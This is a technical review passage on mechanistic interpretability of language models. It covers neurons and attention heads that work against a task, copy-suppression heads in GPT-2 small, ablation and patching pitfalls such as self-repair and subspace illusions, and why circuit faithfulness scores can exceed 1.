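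### Neurons that help a task and neurons that hinder it

Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, deliberately searched for neurons of both signs. Their method, NeuronLLM, uses four-option multiple-choice questions. It scores each neuron by following the probability of the correct option as the neuron's activation grows from zero to its actual value, and adding up the slopes. It repeats this with the options in different orders, because a model can get a question right by luck. It labels the 100 neurons with the highest scores "good" and the 100 with the lowest "bad".

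The researchers then silenced neurons by setting their activations to zero, or excited them by doubling their activations. Because the sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary, adding 1 could strengthen or weaken the neuron, whereas zeroing silences it and doubling strengthens it whatever the sign.

The table shows the change in accuracy relative to each model's original accuracy, averaged over four tasks: recognising names, finding phrases, judging sentiment and commonsense reasoning.

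| Model | Silence good | Double bad | Double good | Silence bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B | −42% | −45% | +14% | +11% |
| Baichuan 2-7B | −46% | −29% | +19% | +19% |
| LLaMA 2-13B | −23% | −26% | +8% | +4% |

The two columns of losses are weak evidence about function, even though changing 100 random neurons did almost nothing. A relative loss of 45% takes LLaMA 2-7B from about 54% of answers right to about 30%, close to the 25% it would get by guessing, and many kinds of damage could cause a drop like that. The gains are stronger evidence, because breaking a random part of a model rarely improves it. Silencing the bad neurons improved accuracy on average, although it made LLaMA 2-7B slightly worse on the phrase-finding task.

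Li and colleagues argue that the two groups work against each other, since changing both at once had the largest effects (−51% and +17% in LLaMA 2-7B). But they tried mixes of good and bad neurons in steps of 10% and reported the best one, so the joint effect would tend to be the largest even if the groups didn't interact.

They also found that neurons that help with commonsense questions can harm sentiment judgments, and vice versa. A neuron is therefore bad only relative to a task. This also helps explain why training leaves such neurons in place. Training lowers the loss on all kinds of text, and a neuron can contribute to that while lowering the score on a particular test by a few points.

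### The replacement value

In the two-path example, ablating the same neuron hurt the output, helped it or did nothing, depending on the replacement value and the input. In large models, the replacement may also put the network into a state that no input would produce. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score answers, says that zero ablation has this problem by construction. Replacing activations with their averages can cause it too. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, which no input produces.

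Zero ablation can even reverse a sign, and Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out how. Removing a component usually shortens the residual stream, so the scale by which the model divides the stream at the end falls from S to S′, and every logit grows. If no other component reacts, the correct word's logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in the component's direct effect)

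Suppose the correct word has a logit of 12, its rival has 10, and an attention head contributes 0.4 to the correct word's logit and nothing to the rival's. Removing the head shrinks the scale so that S/S′ is 1.05. The correct word's logit then changes by 0.6 − 0.42 = +0.18, which wrongly suggests that the head was hurting the correct word. The rival's logit rises more, to 10.5, so the correct word's lead falls from 2 to 1.68. The difference between the two logits therefore gives the head's effect the right sign.

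Rushing and Nanda saw such increases when they zero-ablated a helpful head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. They also ablated another head in that layer and looked at the tokens where it contributed most. The scale shrank on 100% of these tokens with zero ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 91% with a value substituted from other text. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, or holding the scale fixed while ablating.

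The same trouble arises when researchers disturb the input instead. In activation patching, they copy a component's normal activation into the model's run on a corrupted prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting the prompt, using sentences like the earlier one about John, Mary and the milk. One was to add random noise to the vector for the second "John", and the other was to replace that word with "Mary". One head in GPT-2 small's first layer detects the repeated name, which helps the model give the right answer. Restoring this head's normal activation seemed to hurt the model when the prompt was corrupted with noise, but not when the name was swapped.

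Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise breaks the mechanism under study. On normal prompts, the heads that copy the answer put 58% of their attention on the right name. After the name swap, these heads attended just as sharply to the other name, as they should. With the noise, they split their attention between the names, 26% on one and 21% on the other. They therefore recommend replacing words with similar words, so that the corrupted prompt is one the model could receive in ordinary use.

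### Probability can hide a component that pushes down

A fall in probability from 2% to 1% is one percentage point, but it lowers the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 0.7. The same change in log-odds takes a probability from 50% to 33%. Components add to logits, so a suppressor that lowers the log-odds equally in both cases looks 17 times as strong in the second when its effect is measured in percentage points.

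Zhang and Nanda missed a known suppressor when they measured effects on the right name's probability. Head 11.10 of GPT-2 small (head 10 of layer 11) lowers the right name's score in the John and Mary task. In the corrupted run with the swapped name, the original answer had an average probability of only 3%, so no component could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's, which here required a drop of 2.7 points. Head 11.10 caused a drop of 2.2 points, so it went undetected. They detected it when they measured the difference between the two names' logits instead.

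They then replaced all the names with unrelated ones, which cut the original answer's probability to 0.05%. Measuring by logit difference still revealed both of the task's known suppressing heads, but measuring by probability revealed neither. The choice of measure also affects where a model seems to store facts. In GPT-2 XL, patching the last token of a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower" had 4.3 times the effect of patching its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.2 times when measured by logit difference.

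The remedy is to use a measure that is roughly linear in the logits, such as a logit difference or a log probability. A logit difference doesn't change when a neuron lowers the logits of both names equally. This makes it useful for studying how the model chooses between Mary and John, but less useful for testing whether the neuron suppresses names. Heimersheim and Nanda advise recording several measures for every patch, which takes almost no extra compute once the model has run.

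### When later layers make up the difference

Ablating a component changes the input to everything after it, and later components may respond by doing more of the same work. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating one attention layer made another compensate, which they called the Hydra effect. This happened even though the models were trained without dropout, which switches off random activations during training and so might train a network to function with parts missing.

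Rushing and Nanda also looked for self-repair after ablating single attention heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of the smaller models. They define self-repair as the actual change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablating a head removes a direct contribution of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

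Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair in every model family tested. The repair was usually partial and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so the model did better without a head that had been directly promoting the right word. A researcher who ablated the head on one such prompt would wrongly conclude that it had been working against that word.

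Some of the compensation comes from the change in scale, which on a rough estimate makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Another part comes from neurons that normally counteract the head. For example, a head might add 1 to the correct word's logit, and a later neuron might respond by subtracting 0.7, leaving 0.3. If we remove the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The other 0.7 of the head's direct effect counts as self-repair, although no other component has started raising the logit in its place.

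Rushing and Nanda found this pattern in the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, right after a head they had ablated. On most of the tokens they examined, the neuron responsible for the most self-repair had been suppressing the correct word, and suppressed it less once the head's output was removed. The layer as a whole usually favoured the correct word. A few neurons could account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons, the top neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in more than 40% of cases. The neurons involved varied between tokens. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

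The test that identified the erasing heads in the four-layer model therefore also works for opposite-sign neurons. If a neuron suppresses the correct word less when one earlier head is ablated, the neuron is offsetting part of that head's output rather than suppressing the word regardless of its source. A correlation between the neuron and the head isn't enough to show this, since a third component might drive both.

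A small effect after ablation is therefore poor evidence that a component does nothing. Comparing its direct and total effects will reveal the compensation, and path patching or freezing later components will help locate it. Rushing and Nanda think self-repair matters less for deciding which heads belong in a circuit, since a few heads are usually so much more important than the rest that they stand out even when self-repair hides part of their effect. Borderline components are more likely to be wrongly left out of the circuit.

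### Causes that hide one another

Mueller borrows an example from philosophy to describe a related problem, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. By the usual test, something is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by this test neither rock caused it to break.

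Redundant suppressors can hide each other in this way. Take the two-path network, but let two neurons inhibit m instead of one:

m = ReLU(2 − 2n₁ − 2n₂)

When n₁ and n₂ are both 1, m is 0. Ablating either one to zero leaves m at 0, so both look irrelevant, but ablating both raises m to 2. Switching a neuron on can also reveal its effect. On an input where both neurons are 0 and m is 2, switching on n₁ alone lowers m to 0.

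If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, hers breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she had missed. Philosophers call this preemption, and Mueller treats the Hydra effect as an example. Ablating one component at a time will find the first cause but miss the backup, which can be found by ablating the first cause and searching again. Simultaneous causes are harder to find because there is no obvious component to ablate first. Mueller suggests searching over sets of components and injecting high activations where a component is normally inactive.

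Patching an activation from a corrupted run into a normal one tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, and patching a normal activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. When several components can each produce the behaviour, the first test can miss a component that the second detects.

It isn't clear how often such cases occur. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component contributes a measurable part of the total.

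Mueller also warns against multiplying signs along a chain. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker and makes the hiker duck, and ducking keeps the hiker alive. Each causal link is real, but the boulder didn't save the hiker's life. Similarly, in the two-path example, following the chain from the concept through n to the output gives the wrong sign because it leaves out m.

### Patching a direction can create an effect

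Many researchers now patch a direction in a layer's activations instead of a single neuron, because a concept is often spread over several neurons. The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains the direction so that patching it changes the output as much as possible in the desired way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching such a direction can change the output through a path the model doesn't normally use.

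For example, suppose a network has three hidden neurons and an input x that is either 1 or −1. The hidden activations are (x, x, 0), and the output is the first activation plus twice the third. The first neuron carries x to the output. The second neuron's activation is also x, but its output weight is zero. The third neuron could affect the output, but its activation is always zero.

Now run the network with x = 1 and patch activations from x = −1:

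| What we patch | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| First neuron | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 |
| Second and third neurons | (1, −1, 0) | 1 |
| Only the direction (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |

The last patch flips the output as if it had changed x, although it never touches the neuron that carries x. This works because the second neuron differs between the two inputs, and patching along the direction transfers part of that difference to the third neuron, which had been zero until then. Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small that contributes very little to the John and Mary task. They expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two components whose communication bypasses the layer.

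Patching the second and third neurons together has no effect, which reveals the illusion. Another check is to remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers and patch only what remains. Here that is the third neuron, which is zero on both inputs, so the effect disappears. Makelov and colleagues also found that patching directions in the residual stream is less prone to this problem than patching them inside MLP layers.

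"Illusion" may not be the right word, because the second and third neurons can also be described as containing two directions with opposite effects. Patching (0, 1, 1) changes the output by −2, patching (0, 1, −1) changes it by +2, and together they cancel. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that so many layers would contain real signals that cancel exactly, but other researchers have disputed their interpretation.

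In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) centre their account on the cancellation. They prove that the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole state. So patching one part can have a larger effect than patching the whole only if the remaining parts together push the other way. They tested this just before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the entire input. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one trained direction moved the verdict on a film review three times as far as patching the whole state did. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8.

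The excess came mostly from the training objective. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of patching the whole state, instead of rewarding larger effects, its effect was close to the whole state's in 14 models. They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole state alongside that of any learned direction.

Single neurons are also at right angles to each other, so the same sum should hold approximately for the neurons of one layer. If patching one neuron moves the output further than patching its whole layer, other neurons in that layer must be pushing the output the opposite way on those two inputs. The comparison takes one extra run of the model and can show that opposing neurons exist before anyone has identified them.

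## A case followed from one task to all text: heads that suppress copying

In 2022, researchers found that head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (head 10.7) lowers the model's score for the right answer in one kind of sentence. A year later, another team studied the same head across ordinary text and found a more general rule behind this behaviour. Researchers have not revised the function of any other opposite-sign component on so much evidence.

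Unlike a neuron, an attention head such as 10.7 divides its attention at each position among the tokens so far, in proportions that add up to 1, and copies information from the tokens it attends to. Explaining a head therefore means explaining both where it attends and what it writes when it attends there.

A neuron can only add or subtract one fixed vector, while a head's output depends on the tokens it attends to. One head can lower "Mary" in one sentence and "Beijing" in the next, whereas a single neuron would have to lower both words every time. So we shouldn't expect to find a neuron that follows head 10.7's exact rule. But the mistake in this case is just as easy to make with neurons, because researchers measure heads and neurons in the same ways, often on the same narrow sets of prompts.

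### The indirect-object task

*Interpretability in the Wild* studied sentences like the Mary and John example in earlier sections, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right next word is "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of these sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

The proposed circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, and others use that information to shift later heads' attention away from "John". Three later heads, the name movers, then attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit. Eight backup name movers do this instead if researchers ablate the first three.

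The circuit also includes heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, which attend to names and lower their logits. When the researchers replaced either head's direct contribution with its value from a sentence about three unrelated people, the correct name's lead grew. They also examined the weights by giving each head the vector for a name, as if it attended only to that name. In 98% of cases, the name was among the five tokens the head lowered most, compared with 12% for an average head.

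These results establish the sign of what the heads write for names and the sign of their effect on this task, but not their purpose. The researchers speculated that the heads hedge the model's predictions to avoid a large loss when the model is wrong.

They also reported two results that are hard to explain if the heads simply lower the correct name's score. On a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact repeat, which has no grammar and no indirect object, the negative heads still lowered the score of the correct next token. When they ablated the three name movers, both heads lowered the score of "Mary" less, and head 10.7 began to raise it.

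### A rule for any word

*Copy Suppression* explains both results with a three-step rule. Take the text "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

1. Earlier layers predict a word that is already in the text, in this case "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It writes against "love", which lowers that word's logit and makes "war" more likely.

In the sentence about Mary and John, two of the three name movers are in layer 9, so head 10.7 can read their output. They predict "Mary", and head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers that prediction. Head 10.7 follows the same rule as before, but here the copied word is correct, so suppressing it makes the model's prediction worse. If we ablate the name movers, head 10.7 has less of a prediction to suppress.

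The rule also explains what head 10.7 does with random tokens. When the sequence repeats, earlier heads predict the token that came next the first time, and head 10.7 makes that token less likely. Other researchers had already noticed heads that do this and described it as a separate behaviour. *Copy Suppression* scored heads from several model families on both tasks. Among the heads that lowered the right answer on both, those that suppressed it more on one task tended to suppress it more on the other.

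### Tests on ordinary text

The researchers then tested the rule on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They looked for the positions where mean-ablating the head increased the loss most. The top 5% of positions accounted for half of the head's benefit. In 80% of a sample of these positions, the copied word met three conditions, one for each step. It was among the ten most likely predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens the head lowered most.

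This sample includes only positions where the head was especially helpful, so it can't show what the head does elsewhere. The weights can be checked for all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of them, attending to the token makes it one of the ten that the head lowers most. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". In real text, 78% of the tokens that received more than 10% of the head's attention were among the ten it lowered most.

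To check the second step, the researchers gave the head the direction that represents a prediction of one token and calculated which token it would attend to most. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, that was the predicted token itself. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score possible next tokens, so the head might merely have been matching similar vectors. But the match was much weaker when the researchers replaced the prediction with the vector for a token that had just been input. This is good evidence that the head responds to the model's prediction.

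The most demanding test removed everything from the head except the proposed rule. At each position, the researchers let the head use only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They also kept only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' own logits. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If D_rule is the average divergence with this reduced head and D_none is the average with the head's direct effect mean-ablated, then

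share explained = 1 − D_rule / D_none

The result was 76.9%. It rose to 88.1% for the 1% of positions where ablating the head changed the predictions most.

The 76.9% figure depends heavily on the measure, so it isn't simply the share of the head's behavior that is copy suppression. The share is 82% when measured by the change in average loss, but 45% when measured by the average size of the change at each position, which keeps increases and decreases from cancelling. The two restrictions are also fairly lenient. Applied separately, each preserved over half of the effect of many other late heads that aren't suppressors, although head 10.7 scored highest of all on the full test. Copy suppression is clearly the head's main role where the head has a large effect, but much of its smaller influence on individual words remains unexplained.

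The head is useful on average across ordinary text, since removing its direct effect raises the average loss by roughly 0.01 nats, from about 3.03. But it hurts at almost as many positions as it helps. Most heads in the last three layers of GPT-2 small also have a harmful direct effect at more than a quarter of positions.

The measurements also support the idea that the head hedges. Its direct output spreads the model's probabilities more evenly and reduces overconfidence, whereas most heads do the reverse. (The paper's statement, discussed earlier, that removing the head makes the model underconfident is probably a slip.) Copy suppression doesn't always have this effect. In the small model examined in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head instead of after it, and suppression slightly increases the model's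 confidence by raising the correct logits.

### What happens when the name movers are gone

Copy suppression also explains part of the self-repair on the indirect-object task. When the researchers ablated the three name movers, many later components changed their contributions to the correct name's lead. The two negative heads changed theirs because they had less to suppress, and this accounted for 39% of the total change.

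When the name movers predict a name, backup heads attend to it less and negative heads attend to it more. Without that prediction, backup heads copy the name more and negative heads suppress it less, so both changes make the model more likely to predict "Mary".

The 39% applies to one ablation on one task. The explanation of how the heads detect the prediction is also incomplete. The direction that the model uses to score "Mary" doesn't have a large effect on self-repair, although it should if the heads simply read that direction.

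### The inference that was too strong

On the indirect-object task, the right answer is always a name that is already in the text, and the model nearly always predicts it. At least three different rules would therefore produce the same measurements:

| Possible rule | "John gave a drink to" (right answer "Mary") | "All's fair in love and" (right answer "war") |
|---|---|---|
| Lower names already in the text | Lowers "Mary" | Does nothing |
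| Lower the right answer | Lowers "Mary" | Lowers "war" |
| Lower a word the model is about to copy | Lowers "Mary" | Lowers "love" |

Separating these rules requires a prompt on which the model is about to copy the wrong word, or a word that isn't a name. Adding more sentences from the same templates could never separate them.

The original measurements were right, and *Interpretability in the Wild* called its account of the heads' purpose speculation. But the fact that a head lowers the right name on these sentences doesn't show that its function is to oppose right answers or to handle names. The label "negative name mover" makes it especially easy to assume that the head's function is to handle names.

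Adding evidence from the weights didn't solve the problem, because the researchers had tested the weights only on names. A test on the whole vocabulary would have shown that the head treats most other words the same way. Automated methods have a similar limitation if researchers choose the categories in advance. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) scores heads from their weights on 20 relations, such as country to capital, and on a suppressing version of each. A head counts as implementing a relation if it does so for at least 15% of the word pairs tested. A head that suppresses almost every word it attends to would easily be labelled "name suppression", although it doesn't treat names specially. Elhelo and Geva acknowledge that a fixed list can miss other operations, and also developed a method that starts from the words a head affects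 most.

### The same write with the opposite effect

In larger GPT-2 and Pythia models, heads that suppress names can help with the same task that head 10.7 harms. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) repeated the indirect-object study on GPT-2 medium and found one active negative head, 19.1. This head also lowers the logit of whatever token it attends to, but it attends to the second "John", so it suppresses the wrong answer. It had the largest direct effect in favour of "Mary" of any head.

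On a second task, the same head, 19.1, did almost nothing. The model read that a table held a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and it gave the pencil's colour correctly only 49.6% of the time. Head 19.1 spent most of its attention on the first token of the text, which usually means a head is idle. When Merullo and colleagues forced it to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 78.1%. The head's weights were the same throughout, so its effect on each task depended on where it attended.

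Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found helpful suppressing heads in three Pythia models. In the smallest, which has 160 million parameters, the main suppressing head gives 93% of its attention to the second "John" and strongly suppresses that name. Replacing the head's output with an average reduced the correct name's lead from 3.79 to 1.13. However, they selected the head in each model whose replacement hurt performance most, so their search could not have found a head like 10.7.

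These heads resemble head 10.7 in what they write, but they may attend to "John" because it is repeated rather than because the model is about to predict it. Two heads that make the same word less likely don't necessarily follow the same rule.

Dahiya and Blondin also examined copies of the models saved during training, which can help explain why suppressing heads form. Early in training, the models favor "John" for a period. At worst, the smallest model chose the right name only 32% of the time. Several heads were already copying the repeated name, but the future suppressing head gave that name less than 1% of its attention. A thousand training steps later, the head gave it 85%, and the model's accuracy had begun to recover.

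To test whether the missing suppression mattered, the researchers put the fully trained head's weights into the early model and changed nothing else. The average lead of the right name rose from −0.75 to +0.85, which is 35% of the way to its final value. In the two larger models, the same change moved the lead 68% and 41% of the way.

This order fits the theory that suppressing heads form to correct indiscriminate copying. But the theory claims that copying causes suppression to develop, not just that copying comes first. Dahiya and Blondin point out that testing this would require changing how copying develops during training and measuring the effect on suppression.

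### How far suppression generalises

*Copy Suppression* found suppressing heads in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but each had a much smaller direct effect than those in the smaller models. On the indirect-object task, heads no longer divided clearly into those that helped and those that hurt. The researchers suggest that models with more heads spread the same behaviour across more of them. If so, searching for one strong suppressor in a large model may find nothing even if the model suppresses copying.

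Some tasks require suppression. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied models that list several answers to one question, such as the cities of a country. The models first promote all the answers, including those already given. Attention layers then suppress the earlier answers, and MLP layers strengthen that suppression. So neurons contribute to the suppression too, although Yan and Jia examined whole MLP layers and did not attribute the effect to individual neurons.

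Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, told Llama-2 chat models to complete a fact truthfully without using a forbidden word. Forbidding the right answer lowered the odds of the model giving it more than a thousandfold compared with forbidding a wrong one. To find the components responsible, the researchers copied outputs from a run that forbade the right answer into a run that forbade another word, counting only direct effects. In the 7-billion-parameter model, 35 of 1,057 components (28 heads and 7 MLP layers) were enough for the full suppression.

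The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word about 20% of their attention on average, compared with under 1% for the rest. They also tended to lower whatever they attended to. But the 28 heads shared no single pattern. One of them gave the forbidden word only 0.04% of its attention, while a head outside the group attended to it more and had a more suppressive write. So high attention and a suppressive write weren't enough to predict which heads mattered.

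These heads also suppress words that aren't forbidden, as one experiment shows, so "forbidden-word heads" would be the wrong name for them. When the prompt "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" had an irrelevant forbidden word, "floor", the model answered "California" with 96.3% probability. The researchers then changed the instructions to describe the model as an assistant "from California". The suppressing heads attended to "California" and suppressed it, and its probability fell to 17.7%. Restoring the output of only the top suppressing head made "California" the most likely answer again, at 37.3%.

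Copy suppression would predict much the same result, since "California" was in the text and the model was about to output it. The suppressing heads also attended more to the forbidden word when it was the answer the model would otherwise have given. But Wang and colleagues could not fully explain what determines where even one of these heads attends, so the connection remains a plausible guess.

Negation seems like another natural use for suppression. To complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model could promote animals in general and then suppress amphibians. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work on negative heads favours this explanation. Alternatively, the model could build a representation of "not an amphibian" and use it to promote suitable answers directly.

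They tested both possibilities in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using 162 questions, each worded four ways. They projected the output of middle attention layers onto the vocabulary and used another language model to judge the ten tokens raised most and the ten lowered most. In over 80% of examples, at least one raised token matched the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". In just over 30%, at least one lowered token matched the concept being negated, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe".

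The models therefore use both methods, and construction appears to be more important. The two percentages count examples with at least one matching word, so they don't measure how much each method contributes to the answer. A matching word may also be easier to find for "not in Asia", which covers most of the world, than for "Asia". Stronger support for construction comes from later MLP layers, where the researchers found features that promoted suitable answers but could seldom interpret the words those features lowered.

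The models were still often wrong, because later attention layers promoted a wrong answer, such as "bird" for an animal that cannot fly. Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer on only 50.5% of the negated prompts. When Zhou and colleagues let those layers use only the first and current tokens, accuracy rose to 67.8%. A researcher who looked only for components that lower the right answer's logit would have missed these layers.

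## What tests of whole circuits show about the parts left out

Researchers can test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the model still behaves as before. This also tests whether they were right to leave those parts out. If the omitted parts mostly push against the right answer, the circuit will do the task better than the full model it is supposed to explain.

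### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*Interpretability in the Wild* asked that a circuit be minimal (contain no unnecessary components) as well as faithful and complete. Later work often turns faithfulness and completeness into normalised scores. Let m be a measure of behaviour averaged over prompts, usually the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. Researchers measure it for the full model, for the circuit alone, for the rest of the model with the circuit ablated, and with everything ablated. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define

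faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. A completeness of 0 means that the rest of the model does no better than a model with everything ablated.

Gao and Gao (2026) point out in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* that the original minimality criterion is lenient, since it counts a head as necessary if removing it matters after other heads have been removed. Backup heads can therefore stay in a circuit even though removing one of them from the intact model may change nothing.

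In a small example, a model has three components whose effects on the right answer's lead are additive. A adds 3, B adds 1, and N subtracts 1. The lead is 0 with all three ablated, so the full model's lead is 3.

| Circuit | Lead with only the circuit | Faithfulness | Lead without the circuit | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and N | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 4 | 1.33 | −1 | −0.33 |
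| A and N | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving out N gives a faithfulness of 1.33, so the circuit scores a third higher than the full model. The last row is more worrying, because A alone gets perfect scores on both tests even though it omits B and N, whose effects cancel. When effects are additive, as they are here, faithfulness and completeness always sum to 1, so measuring completeness as well as faithfulness adds no information.

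Completeness becomes informative when components interact. Suppose instead that D adds 3 to the lead, and that E adds the same 3 only if D is ablated. A circuit containing only D has a faithfulness of 1. But when D is ablated, E adds its 3, so the lead stays at 3 and completeness is 1. This shows that the circuit leaves out a backup, E.

### Circuits that beat the model

Scores above 1 do occur in practice. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested four circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. One was the 26-head circuit that researchers had found by hand. The others came from automated methods, which choose among the connections between components. ACDC removes a connection if the model's output barely changes without it, EAP-IG estimates each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. These are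 the faithfulness scores with three kinds of replacement value:

| Circuit | Mean | Resampled | Learned constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| ACDC | 1.17 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| EAP-IG | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Edge Pruning | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

It is tempting to conclude that ACDC and Edge Pruning left out the heads that suppress the right name. But Zhang and colleagues give no cause for the scores above 1. The table also suggests that omission can't be the whole explanation, because each circuit omits the same connections in all three columns and the excess appears only with mean ablation. The replacement values must matter too. (The learned constants are a special case, since training chose them to keep the circuit's output close to the model's.)

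Gao and Gao offer much better evidence about the cause. They studied how Qwen3-4B learns an arbitrary labelling from its prompt. A typical prompt lists up to twelve short sentences, with "foo" after the pleasant ones and "bar" after the complaints, and ends with an unlabelled sentence. Attention heads called readers find earlier sentences of the same kind and copy their labels. Other heads, called brakes, push the output away from the most recent label.

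Removing 24 brakes raised the right label's lead by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. Removing the brakes also left the model biased towards the most recent label, so they correct a real bias even though they look harmful when measured by the right label's lead. Testing heads one at a time can easily miss them. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing any single head changed the lead by at most 0.12 nats, but removing 24 brakes together raised it by 1.90.

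To test their circuit, Gao and Gao kept the heads they had identified and replaced the output of every other head with its value from a similar prompt. They did this only at the last token, so the test covers how the model reads out the answer but not how it stores the labels earlier in the prompt. A circuit of 189 heads and the late MLP layers did better than the intact model, raising the lead from 0.55 to 1.44 nats with labels like "foo" and "bar", and from 1.14 to 2.40 with rarer ones like "zorp" and "quil". Its faithfulness by the normalised formula is about 2.3 in both cases.

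In this study, removing only the omitted heads of layers 20 to 27 raised the lead by 0.40 and 0.99 nats for the two kinds of label, and removing those of layers 28 to 35 raised it by 0.35 and 0.65. Removing the omitted heads of the earlier layers lowered it slightly. So the omitted late heads, taken together, were reducing the right label's lead.

Gao and Gao nevertheless call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. The circuit can do the task, but completeness requires more than that. The intact model's lead is less than half of the circuit's, so any explanation of the model's confidence has to include the heads that were left out.

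The instruction-tuned version of the same model shows that a good completeness score doesn't rule out missing opponents. Removing the 189 heads lowered the lead about as much as removing every head (0.61 and 1.00 nats, compared with 0.60 and 1.00), so completeness is close to 0. But keeping only those heads gave a lead 0.43 and 1.29 nats above the intact model's, though the uncertainty is wide enough to include no difference. If effects added up, a circuit couldn't have a completeness of 0 and a faithfulness well above 1. The leftover heads probably suppress a label only while the readers are copying it, much as head 10.7 does in GPT-2 small. Without the readers they have nothing to suppress, so the completeness test can't detect them.

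A circuit can also outperform the model because of a mistake in the ablation. An earlier circuit of 79 heads seemed to exceed the intact model by 0.49 nats on labels like "foo" and "bar". Gao and Gao had taken the replacement activations from the next prompt in their file, which had the same sentences with a different pair of labels, so the replacements still carried information about the right answer. With properly matched prompts, the same circuit fell 0.28 nats short of the model.

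### Two scores for two purposes

Whether a faithfulness above 1 is good depends on what the circuit is for. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observe that some researchers use faithfulness to find the components that help with a task, while others use it to find every component that measurably influences the task, including those that hurt performance. Their benchmark for interpretability methods, *MIB*, therefore gives each method two scores.

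Both scores use a ranking of the model's connections. The benchmark builds circuits from the top of the ranking at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measures faithfulness f(k) when the circuit contains a proportion k. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the resulting curve, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1:

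CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

A higher CPR is better, with no upper limit, while the best CMD is 0. A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would get a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. If its circuits instead scored 1.5 at nearly every size, its CPR would improve to about 1.5 and its CMD would worsen to about 0.5. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests using CMD when the aim is to explain the model's full algorithm, including unwanted behaviour.

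Large circuits dominate both scores. The three largest sizes are 20%, 50% and 100% of the connections, and the range from 20% to 100% makes up 80% of the area. This is also why random circuits get a CPR of about 0.25, which is the area one would expect if a random half of the connections did nothing for the task and faithfulness then rose in a straight line to 1 as the rest were added.

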